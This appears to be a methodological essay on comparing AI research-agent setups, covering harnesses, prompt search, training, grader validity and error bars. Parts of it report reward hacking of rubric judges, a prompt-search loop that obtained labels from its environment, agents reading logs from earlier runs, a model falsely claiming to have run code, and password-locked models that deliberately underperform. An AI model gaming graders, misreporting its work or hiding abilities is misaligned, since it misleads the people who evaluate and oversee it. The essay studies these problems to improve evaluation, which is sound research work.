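On CORE-Bench, Claude Code helped one Claude model and hurt another. *The Agentic Scientist*, from Sakana AI, reports a broader test. Its five tasks were to improve a learned optimiser, a model that predicts frames of Pong, a method for finding interpretable features inside language models, a predictor for tables of data, and a program that tunes other programs' settings. Codex and Claude Code each ran with four models, while Pi and OpenCode, two harnesses from other developers, each ran with three. Every run went through 20 rounds of ideas and ended with a paper, which OpenAI's o4-mini reviewed and scored from 1 to 10.

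Newer models generally scored higher, and changing the harness around a given model made little difference. OpenCode ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Harnesses built by the models' own developers had no consistent advantage. Codex tied with Pi on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code ranked between OpenCode and Pi on Opus 5.

Each of the 14 pairs of harness and model produced one paper on each of five tasks, 70 in total, so some of these changes in rank may be luck. All four harnesses also worked inside the same larger scaffold, which ran the rounds of ideas, checked experiments against rubrics and organised the writing. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of coding harness matters little once that larger scaffold is in place. It can't show how much the larger scaffold contributes, because every arm used it.

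In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Kimi K3 in Pi each tried to improve a reinforcement learning program. Kimi in Pi reached scores similar to Claude's at a quarter of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex followed its instructions so literally that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm. *The Agentic Scientist* treats this as evidence that the base model can matter a great deal. That may be true, but each model ran in a different harness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

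### How two changes combine

Researchers can separate the effects of two changes with a factorial design, which tests every combination of them. For a prompt and a scaffold that means four arms: neither change, the new prompt alone, the new scaffold alone, and both. Call their scores S₀, Sₚ, Sₛ and Sₚₛ. The interaction is the gain from both changes minus the sum of their separate gains:

(Sₚₛ − S₀) − [(Sₚ − S₀) + (Sₛ − S₀)] = Sₚₛ − Sₚ − Sₛ + S₀

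Suppose the plain model scores 40, the new prompt alone raises this to 50, the new scaffold alone raises it to 55, and the two together raise it to 60. The separate gains of 10 and 15 add up to 25, but the joint gain is only 20, so the interaction is −5. A developer who added the prompt first would credit each part with 10 points, while one who added the scaffold first would credit the scaffold with 15 and the prompt with 5. Both splits are valid, and averaging them gives the Shapley value from game theory, which is 12.5 points for the scaffold and 7.5 for the prompt.

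A positive interaction means each change makes the other more useful. In SciAgentGym, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL 4B's score by 5.5 points with tools and 0.4 points without them, an interaction of +5.1 points. One would expect this because the training consists of examples of tool use.

Negative interactions are harder to interpret. If a model scores 80% and either change alone takes it to 95%, the interaction cannot be higher than −10, because no score can exceed 100%. The two changes might work in entirely different ways and still seem to overlap. An interaction is also noisier than the difference between two arms. If all four scores have independent errors of the same size, measuring the interaction with equal precision takes twice as many runs in each arm.

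The design needs 12 arms to cover the methods in this debate, combining a plain or searched prompt, a scaffold that is off or on, and a helper model that is absent, untrained or trained. Testing every arm on the figure-replication study's 68 held-out tasks, with eight attempts per task, would take at most 6,528 hours of attempts, about a sixth of what Faraday's training could have used. The prompt searches would add to this, and each setup may need its own search because a prompt that suits the plain model may not suit the model in a scaffold.

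The comparison should include no helper, an untrained helper and a trained helper, because adding a model and training it are different changes. On Asawa and colleagues' tax problems, adding an untrained advisor made results worse, and about half of the gain from training it only made up for that loss.

### Prompt search followed by training

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) ran an early version of this experiment with prompts and weights in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*. Their method, BetterTogether, alternates between optimizing the prompt and fine-tuning the weights. A model attempts the training questions, and a search puts some of its successful attempts into the prompt as worked examples. The model then attempts the questions again with the new prompt and is fine-tuned to imitate its successful attempts. Finally, the search chooses new examples for the tuned model. The model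 generates all the examples itself, so no knowledge comes from a stronger model.

Mistral 7B answered 17.2% of HotPotQA questions correctly at the start, 33.8% after prompt search alone, 22.9% after fine-tuning alone and 37.6% after the full sequence. A second round of search without any training left the score at 33.8%, so the extra round does not explain the final gain. The full sequence gave the best result, but its gain of 20.4 points was 1.9 points less than the sum of the gains from each method alone, so the two methods overlapped a little. Some combination of the two scored highest in seven of the nine pairings of model and task.

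The order could matter a lot. On Iris, where a model identifies flowers from their measurements, Mistral scored 66.7% when the prompt search came after training and 30.7% when it came before. The interaction is +6.1 in the first order and −29.9 in the second. Soylu and colleagues replaced the searched prompt with the plain one in the training examples, which may be why training afterwards undid most of what the search had gained. The test set had only 50 flowers, but a gap of 36 points, averaged over three runs, is hard to attribute to chance.

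Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, repeated the idea with reinforcement learning. They used MIPROv2 to search for instructions and worked examples, froze the resulting prompts and then trained the weights with a version of GRPO for programs that call a model several times. They tested this on HoVer, the privacy task PUPA and Banking77, in which a model sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types. All scores are averages over three runs.

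| Task and model | Plain | Prompt search | Training | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.4 | 59.4 | 63.7 | 63.7 | −1.0 |
| Banking77, Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 69.1 | +2.9 |
| PUPA, Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | −5.1 |
| PUPA, Qwen3 8B | 78.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 | −2.0 |
| HoVer, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 63.4 | 60.2 | 68.3 | +4.2 |
| HoVer, Qwen3 8B | 60.6 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 | −8.2 |
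| Average | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 | −1.5 |

Ziems and colleagues think combining prompt search with training works because a better prompt leads to better early attempts, which give training more to learn from. Llama's results on HoVer fit this explanation. Training alone added less than a point, but training after prompt search added almost five. Qwen started from nearly the same score as Llama but learned the task well from training alone, and training after prompt search added only 2.2 points.

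Some examples from HoVer suggest why the gains can overlap: prompt search and training both taught the program to write keywords instead of full sentences. For a claim about two actors in a web series, the plain program searched with a full sentence and found none of the three documents it needed. With the prompt found by prompt search, it used the query "Alex Wise Iron Fist character" and found two. The trained model used a longer list of names and found all three.

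Searching for prompts before training, as in the combined arm, would add only about 4% to the computing time, since training took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 processors and prompt search took 1.4 hours on one. A better training recipe could still change the conclusion. When Ziems and colleagues grouped whole attempts together, changed the training objective and tuned some settings, training alone took Qwen to 75.3 on HoVer, compared with 71.5 in the table for both methods together. Other versions of search and training might also combine differently.

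In the scores that Tiwari and colleagues reported, the gain from using GEPA and reinforcement learning together was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, by 5.1 points on CodeIO and 4.3 points on the hard version of HoVer. Using both methods often gives the best score, but adding up their separate gains usually overestimates the combined gain.

### Controls for a small director

Using a small trained model to direct a large frozen one adds another model, separates direction from coding, introduces new instructions and brings in whatever the small model learned in training. The following controls help to separate the effects of these changes.

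| Control | What it tests | In the Faraday study |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | Whether the director is worth adding | Yes, with the same time limit |
| Untrained small model as director | The effect of training by itself | Yes |
| Second copy of the large model as director | Whether dividing the work is enough without training | No |
| Small model without the large one | Whether the small model could do the work itself | In part, with a separately trained version |
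| Searched prompt for the large model | Whether better instructions give the same gain | Yes, with a short search |
| Searched prompt for the untrained director | Whether instructions could replace its training | No |
| The same advice on every task | Whether the director adapts or repeats a general lesson | No |
| Another large model | Whether the director suits only the model it trained with | In part |

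Falck and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen director the same long instructions as Faraday, while GPT-5.5 working alone in Codex had only a one-line prompt and Codex's built-in instructions. The difference in instructions could explain part of Faraday's lead over Codex, but none of its lead over untrained Qwen.

The study did not test GPT-5.5 directing a second copy of itself. If that setup had scored as well as Faraday, the division of labour would explain Faraday's lead over Codex, and training would only have made a small model good enough to direct. If it had scored no better than Codex alone, training must have taught Qwen something about directing research that GPT-5.5 does not do by default. Faraday could be better value in either case, since a director with 27 billion parameters should cost much less to run than a second copy of GPT-5.5.

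*AdviSD* included a control in which the advisor was an untrained second copy of the fixed model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this copy was a better advisor than a small model trained with GRPO alone.

Falck and colleagues also tested whether Faraday depends on the coding model it trained with. They took a version trained only with GPT-5.4 mini and gave it GPT-5.5 instead. Its scores on the held-out tasks rose, which supports their hope that one trained director could stay useful as coding models improve. But a stronger coder would probably raise any director's score. If untrained Qwen had also directed both coding models, comparing the two directors' score gains would show whether Faraday's training becomes more or less valuable as the coder improves.

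## Graders, held-out tasks and error bars

A comparison with equal budgets and matched arms can still give the wrong answer if one arm has adapted to the grader. The rubric judge that scored Faraday in the final test also supplied its training reward. If that judge overrates a habit such as writing long reports, training reinforces the habit and the final score rises even if the science is no better.

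Prompt search has the same problem to the extent that it uses the same judge. Claude read the judge's comments when it rewrote the Codex prompt, but the search used far fewer graded attempts than training did. Plain Codex and Claude Code received no feedback from the judge.

### How an arm learns a judge's taste

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B using GRPO and a rubric judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the new answers against the same rubrics, but training did not use the panel's grades.

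With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. On science questions, this share rose from 63% to 75% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 19% and 28%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied a required point, or made a loosely related statement.

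The rubrics left things out, so a better judge only partly solved the problem. When a model had been trained with the stronger judge, grader models using the rubrics ranked its answers above the untrained model's, but grader models judging overall quality without a rubric ranked them below. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Falck and colleagues suggest that their grading method may be harder to exploit. Faraday never saw the rubrics, and the judge could inspect and rerun the code instead of relying on the write-up. GPT-5.5 is also a much stronger judge than GPT-4o mini. But Mahmoud and colleagues also hid the rubrics from their model during training, and it still learned what the weak judge would accept.

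Prompt search can adapt to a judge simply by copying its vocabulary. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system that identified defects and explained its reasoning. A new prompt raised the judge's acceptance rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports another production failure, in which a prompt-search loop obtained the correct labels from its environment. Copied phrases or answers are much easier for a person to notice in a prompt than in a model's weights.

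Scaffolds that let a judge pick the best of many attempts are also vulnerable to the judge's errors, even though they change neither prompt nor weights. If the judge badly overrates one attempt in 100, a batch of 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one of these.

Developers can make a judge harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model cannot rely on the same criteria throughout. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. The training judge scored the model about the same as after ordinary training, and a stronger judge gave it higher scores on unfamiliar tasks.

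### Checking Faraday's judge against experts

Falck and colleagues had 20 researchers with finished or unfinished PhDs rank attempts without knowing which agent had made them. In one study, 19 of them produced 76 rankings, each covering six attempts at one of ten tasks. The study compared the rubric judge with a simpler judge that used the same model but one fixed set of instructions for every task. It measured agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ:

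τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and a human | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and a human | 0.15 | about 58% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
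| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Simpler judge, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |

The rubric judge agreed with the experts hardly more often than the simpler judge did. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, humans agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time. If humans had no preference between the judges, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine (p = 0.109). The rubric judge's main advantage was consistency, which makes training more stable, but a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake.

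These figures probably understate how well the judge agrees with experts on ordinary tasks, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. The experts also disagreed with one another a good deal. But all ten tasks came from the training set, so the study did not test the judge on the AI-for-science papers used for the held-out comparison.

A second study tested whether experts agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a clear win. Each of the 41 rankings compared three attempts, one each by Faraday, Claude and Codex, and the judge had already scored Faraday's at least 0.2 higher than both others. The experts ranked Faraday first in 29 rankings (71%), compared with 33% expected from random ranking. They preferred it to Claude in 80% of rankings and to Codex in 88%.

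This is good evidence that the judge's large margins in Faraday's favour usually reflect something experts can see, but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that experts prefer Faraday on average. Suppose the judge gives Faraday such a lead in 20 of 100 comparisons, and humans rank Faraday first in 14 of those. Faraday's total would be 54 if they also ranked it first in 40 of the other 80, but only 30, slightly worse than chance, if they did so in 16. The study would produce the same result in both cases because its experts ranked only comparisons with large leads for Faraday. To distinguish the two cases, experts would have to rank randomly chosen attempts, including those where the judge preferred Claude or Codex.

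### Why scores on familiar tasks run high

Faraday made about 218 attempts at each training task and learned from grades based on that task's rubric. Its results on those tasks therefore reflect anything it learned about the particular papers and rubrics. It beat Claude and Codex less often on the held-out tasks, but those came from a different field, which may explain part of the drop.

A prompt search inflates the validation score of the prompt it selects, because that prompt scored best partly by luck. The inflation is large when there are few validation tasks. If ten prompts each have a 60% chance of solving each of 25 tasks, the best score among them will be about 75% on average. Choosing the best of several saved versions of a trained model inflates its validation score in the same way.

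*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final test. It describes tuning on the final test items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

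Splitting a small benchmark into training and test sets leaves very few problems for the final test. Asawa and colleagues split a 100-problem tax benchmark into 75 problems for training and 25 for testing.

### An error bar for 25 problems

On those 25 problems, GPT-5.2 scored 67.2% alone and 85.6% with a trained advisor. A different sample of 25 equally suitable problems would have given somewhat different scores. If a model answers each of n problems once and gets a share p right, the standard error from sampling the problems is

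√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is √(0.672 × 0.328 / 25), or 9.4 points, for GPT-5.2 alone and 7.0 points with the advisor. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference would be √(9.4² + 7.0²), or 11.7 points. The 18.4-point gap is about 1.6 times that. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly −5 to 41 points, so it includes zero.

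Both arms answered the same 25 problems, so researchers can compare them problem by problem. For example, one arm might solve 17 and the other 21. If the better arm solves everything the other does and four more, the paired standard error is 7.3 points, and the 16-point gap is 2.2 standard errors. If it instead solves six problems that the other arm misses and misses two that the other solves, the paired standard error is 10.9 points, and the gap is 1.5 standard errors. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each problem to know how strong the evidence is.

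Even 2.2 standard errors is less convincing than it sounds, because the arms differ on only four problems, and four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that the usual formulas often produce error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 100% on 36 algebra proofs in the study by Pandey and colleagues, the formula above gives an error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 90% to 100%.

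Repeating runs reduces another kind of noise, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between problems, D, from the variation between answers to the same problem, P. With k answers to each problem, the standard error of the average is

√((D + P/k) / n).

The scores on the tax problems are all multiples of 0.8%, which is what five runs of 25 problems would produce. If so, the formula for single answers overstates the standard error. Suppose half of the variance comes from differences between answers to the same problem. Averaging five runs would then reduce the standard error of the difference from 11.7 to 9.1 points, and the gap would be 2.0 standard errors even without pairing. The advisor probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. More runs could not reduce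 the standard error below 8.3 points in this example, because they would add no new problems.

Pairing and averaging work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for one unpaired run of each to give a clear result. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends that researchers report the paired differences and their standard errors, not just an error bar for each model.

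In the figure-replication study, a single paper supplied as many as 13 tasks, and an agent that misunderstands the paper may fail all of them. The 68 held-out tasks therefore provide less information than 68 unrelated tasks would, and the standard error should account for the clustering of tasks by paper.

None of these calculations accounts for chance variation in training or prompt search. Falck and colleagues made eight attempts at each test task, which averages out much of the variation between attempts, but they tested only one trained Faraday and one searched prompt. In the chemistry study by Exler and colleagues, repeated runs of one prompt search ended more than 20 points apart. A fair comparison should repeat both the search and the training from different random seeds, though training a second Faraday would be expensive.

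### Keeping runs apart

Error bars also assume that runs are independent. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe how this assumption failed at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built a team of agents called Albert, which had to discover the invented scientific laws of virtual worlds by experimenting with simulated instruments. In early runs, the agents could sometimes see logs and working directories from previous attempts, and some tried to read them instead of relying on new experiments.

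When an agent reads old logs, its run no longer measures independent discovery, though Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as moral cheating because the logs are useful evidence for solving the problem. If runs share files, later ones can benefit from earlier ones, and an arm tested last may win because of another arm's work. Rowstron and Chadha therefore isolated each run and restricted its memory. To test memory across runs, they used a separate condition in which agents could save general strategies but not specific parameters or answers.

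Leaks can also come from the task materials. The US standards agency NIST describes a loophole in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, that involved the code's version history. Public logs let other researchers check how much it had affected the leaderboard. In figure replication, agents need internet access for some experiments but could also use it to look for the original plot, so researchers have to check the logs as well as isolate runs from each other.

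### A protocol for comparing the arms

The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol calls for researchers to set a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage. NAAIMES adds preregistration, in which researchers write down and review their plan before the experiment begins.

1. Choose the main comparison, the budget and the smallest gain that would matter. Use a pilot on separate tasks to estimate how many test tasks and attempts are needed to detect it.
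2. Divide the tasks into exploratory, tuning and test sets. Keep all tasks from the same paper in the same set, and do not look at the test set during development.
3. Fix the main grader's model version, instructions, rubrics and number of grades per attempt. Have experts grade a random sample of work from every arm without knowing which arm produced it.
4. Choose a second grader that no arm has used for training, prompt search or selecting answers. It should use a different model and also judge overall quality without the rubric. Regrading all the held-out attempts by Faraday, Claude and plain Codex would take 1,632 gradings, or at most 272 hours at ten minutes each, less than 1% of the time available for Faraday's training attempts.
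5. Fix the random seeds and the number of searches, training runs and test attempts. Report all of them, including failures, instead of picking the best.
6. Decide when each search or training run will stop and how to choose the version for the final test. A rule based only on the training judge's reward can fail, because in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues that reward kept rising after the panel's scores had stopped improving.
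7. Start every run in a clean environment and keep its full log. Run the final test once, and publish the results for each task with paired error bars under both graders.

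## Does training add an ability or uncover one, and does the gain carry over?

Suppose a language model answers 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and fine-tuning raises this to 70%. If training uncovered knowledge the model already had, 70% is the better estimate of what the original model could do, and the 40% score was due to poor elicitation. But the 70% score is weak evidence of the original model's ability if training taught it new chemistry. The distinction also matters to developers, because a better prompt is much more likely to match the gain from training when the model already has the ability.

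To tell whether training added an ability or uncovered one, researchers can check how little training produces the gain, whether a prompt reaches the same score, and whether the gain also appears on unrelated tasks. Knowing the type of training is not enough. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that imitation of good examples can pass on behaviour the model would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent if a strong penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The starting score is not enough either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before training.

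### How little training is enough

A model that already has an ability should need only a small push to show it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by training a few randomly chosen parameters and leaving all the others alone. If s₀ is the score before training, s the score after full fine-tuning and sₖ the score after training only k parameters, the share of the gap recovered is

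(sₖ − s₀) / (s − s₀).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In the chemistry example, recovering half the gap would take the model from 40% to 55%.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little for a chemistry course, so if training only these parameters improves a model's score, most of what the model needs for the gain must already be in its other weights. The 100 parameters could, however, hold a rule about how to lay out an answer, which can also raise a score.

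Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model takes in during training. A model's loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions: 1 bit if the model gave that answer a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits if it gave it 1/16. The information absorbed is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each train on 100 examples and end with a loss of 0.5 bits. One has a loss of 4 bits on the first five examples and 0.5 on the rest, so it absorbs 5 × 3.5, or 17.5 bits. The other has a loss of 4 bits on the first 80 and absorbs 280. They start and finish level, but the second model had far more to learn. The measure needs the same care as the parameter count, because a model also absorbs bits early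 in training when it learns the answer format.

Neither number means much without a comparison. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to look for unwanted behaviour. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter. The model then claimed to have run code 64% as strongly as when they updated the whole adapter, and showed no sign of the other two behaviours. When they updated the whole adapter, the model learned all three behaviours, which hid the difference between them.

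All of these models can write an angry reply, so the study is about tendencies, not abilities. A similar test of scientific ability would need to vary the amount of training and include a control, ideally a comparable model known to lack the skill. The length of a reinforcement learning run is a poor substitute for such a test, because it might take many attempts to bring out even an ability the model already had.

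### Tests with a known hidden ability

When training improves an ordinary model, nobody knows whether it added an ability or uncovered one. Researchers can get round this by hiding an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

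Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to unlock a hidden ability. It also unlocked other abilities hidden behind the same password, and even some behind different ones. This supports using unrelated tasks to test whether training uncovered an ability or added it, since demonstrations of one task are unlikely to have taught the model another. Reinforcement learning still often worked when only grades were available, though fine-tuning may be less reliable without good demonstrations.

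Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on password-locked models and on a new kind they designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the new kind. They therefore recommend fine-tuning, where possible, for anyone who needs to know what a model can do.

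If a prompt matches the trained model's score, the original model probably already had the ability, unless the prompt contains the missing knowledge. Their result means that failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that training added an ability, because the prompts may have failed to bring out one that was already there. Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than those that ordinary training leaves unused.

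### Trained advisors and stronger models

The right prompt could get a frozen model to do anything it does with an advisor's text. Depending on its content, the advice can draw on an ability the model already has, such as checking a calculation, or give it knowledge it may lack, such as the translation of a word.

Asawa and colleagues trained their advisors with cheap models, then paired them with stronger ones without retraining. The first model listed for each task is the one used in training.

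| Task | Frozen model | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax problems (% correct) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang translation (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repair (average steps, lower is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
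| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

On translation, the advisor helped stronger models less. GPT-5 alone scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini with the advisor, and close to a human expert's score of 51.6. The advisor raised GPT-5's score by 1.6 points, which is probably a real gain (p ≈ 0.03), but GPT-5 already had most of what the advisor could provide. We would expect this pattern if the advisor mainly supplied knowledge.

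The tax problems show the opposite pattern. The gain grew from 12.0 points with GPT-4.1 mini to 18.4 with GPT-5.2, although the two models scored almost the same without help. Each problem comes with the complete filing instructions, so the advisor had few facts to add. More likely, it got GPT-5.2 to apply rules the model could already follow. But the test set is too small to show that the advisor helped GPT-5.2 more than GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.2 also made a second attempt after reading the advice, and the extra attempt may account for part of its gain.

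In software repair, the advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17% without reducing the share of problems it fixed. The paper's abstract gives 24.6%, but that is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor also saved GPT-5 one step out of eight, even though it had trained with a model from another company.

The advice carried over to new models but apparently not to new tasks. Advisors trained to match users' preferences left GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics problems essentially unchanged. An advisor trained on the preferred length of reviews did not harm GPT-5 mini's performance in mathematics, translation or predicting the output of code. The lack of harm is reassuring, since fine-tuning a model directly can damage its other abilities. The results also suggest that each advisor had learned something specific to its task.

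### Faraday outside its training conditions

Faraday still led on papers from unfamiliar fields, but by a smaller margin. An earlier version did better with a stronger coding tool, without further training. Falck and colleagues also tried two larger changes.

Falck and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variations on figures from ten papers. Half of the variations kept the claim but changed the dataset or environment, and half tested a different claim in the same setting. The judge scored Faraday above Codex on 19 of the 20. Half of the papers came from the training set, so Faraday had practised on closely related tasks. The invented experiments have no original figures, and Falck and colleagues had not checked the judge against experts on such tasks.

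The other test removed most of the limits on time and computing. Falck and colleagues chose one figure from each of eight papers, expecting each figure to take less than eight hours to replicate on eight B300 processors, and gave Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 the resources to do so at full scale. Faraday had the higher average score and won on five of the eight. With one run each, Faraday would win at least five 36% of the time even if the two agents were equally good. The judge had also not been validated at this scale, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

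These tests cannot show whether training added an ability or uncovered one, but the sizes of the models offer some evidence. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, nearly 200 times as many as Qwen has, so Qwen probably contains little scientific knowledge that GPT-5.5 lacks. If GPT-5.5 runs a fuller experiment under Faraday's direction, it probably already had the ability to do so. Training may therefore have given Qwen a new ability that uncovered an existing one in GPT-5.5.

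Faraday's requests to GPT-5.5 are also prompts, so the failed prompt search showed only that one fixed prompt was not enough. Some of the gain may also come from Faraday's own work, such as judging results and deciding when to stop.

### Practice on hundreds of optimisation problems

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover trains a model on one open problem and has to start again for the next. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on many problems could teach a model to improve solutions in general, including what to change in a program and what to keep.

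Lee and colleagues collected 371 optimisation tasks, including producing mathematical constructions, solving programming-contest problems, writing fast code for graphics processors and finding equations that fit scientific data. They ran Qwen3.5-397B on these tasks in OpenEvolve, a scaffold that repeatedly asks a model to improve earlier programs. This produced 156,731 usable records, each containing a program and the model's revision of it. They then fine-tuned four smaller models on about 30,000 records, from 355 of the tasks, in which the revision was better than the original. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on every record, including the failures, made it worse on a mathematical problem than it was before fine-tuning.

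The trained models then ran in OpenEvolve for 100 rounds on each of 22 held-out tasks. The table shows the average relative gain on ten of these tasks and the average score out of 100 on six programming problems.

| Base model | Gain on ten tasks | Programming, before training | Programming, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.6% | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.4% | 14.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 24.2 | 24.6 |
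| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 32.5 | 46.0 |

The paper's headline gain of about 10% is for the 9B model, and most of it comes from one task, packing 26 circles into a square. The untrained 9B model scored 1.17 on this task, worse than the untrained 4B model's 1.68, so its low score may have been bad luck. Training raised the 9B model's score by 65% to 1.94, but the best human solution scores 2.63. Without this task, the average gain is about 4%. Some scores fell after training, including a 62% drop for the 4B model on a problem about matrices with large determinants.

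There is still good evidence that some of the training carried over to new tasks. Performance on held-out tasks rose by 14.1% on average as the number of training tasks grew from 15 to 355. On a convolution problem, the trained 9B model rewrote the program with JAX, a fast numerical library that appears often in the training records for other problems.

Evolution Fine-Tuning gave the model a head start on two math problems, but the advantage nearly disappeared when the model also trained on the problems themselves. Lee and colleagues ran an open-source version of TTT-Discover, which does that further training, on Qwen3-8B with and without their fine-tuning. Both versions reached the same score for packing 26 circles, and their scores on Erdős' minimum overlap problem differed only in the sixth decimal place.

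The fine-tuning probably added some ability, because the examples came from a model more than 40 times larger than any model trained on them. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a prompt describing the same strategies would have helped as much. They used OpenEvolve both to collect the examples and to test the models, and they acknowledge that the gains might not carry over to stronger scaffolds.

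### Do stronger models make hand-built scaffolds obsolete?

A gain can also fail to carry over to the next generation of models. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use growing computing power outperform, in the long run, methods that build in human knowledge. A scaffold that tells an agent when to plan, which idea to extend and when to start afresh builds in its developer's knowledge of how to do research. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes the hypothesis that a sufficiently capable model could work out such procedures for itself, leaving little for the scaffold to add. Falck and colleagues use a similar argument in favour of training.

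The strongest evidence for this view comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which gave agents 24 hours and one A100 graphics processor for each machine-learning competition and added the usual parts of a scaffold one at a time. Letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of sending a finished script to a program that ran it, made by far the largest difference. After that, four rules for choosing which earlier solution to improve gave similar results. The largest gap between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with an interval that included zero. The agent won a medal in 55.7% of competitions, but this fell to 45.2% when it was encouraged to delegate to sub-agents and to 33.3% when three agents worked in parallel and sent each other messages. That comparison used only 14 tasks, so the exact losses are uncertain.

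Brilliantov and colleagues also compared their plain agent, a single long session called Malena, with four published scaffolds. Using GLM-5.2 throughout, Malena won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions and the best of the four scaffolds in 47.1%. They repeated part of the comparison on 40 scientific research tasks, where the aim was to beat the best published result. With GLM-5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% and a multi-agent scaffold called AiScientist on 17.5%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7% and 27.1%. In the competitions, a more elaborate scaffold had the higher average only with the weaker Gemma 4 31B, and that difference could have been chance.

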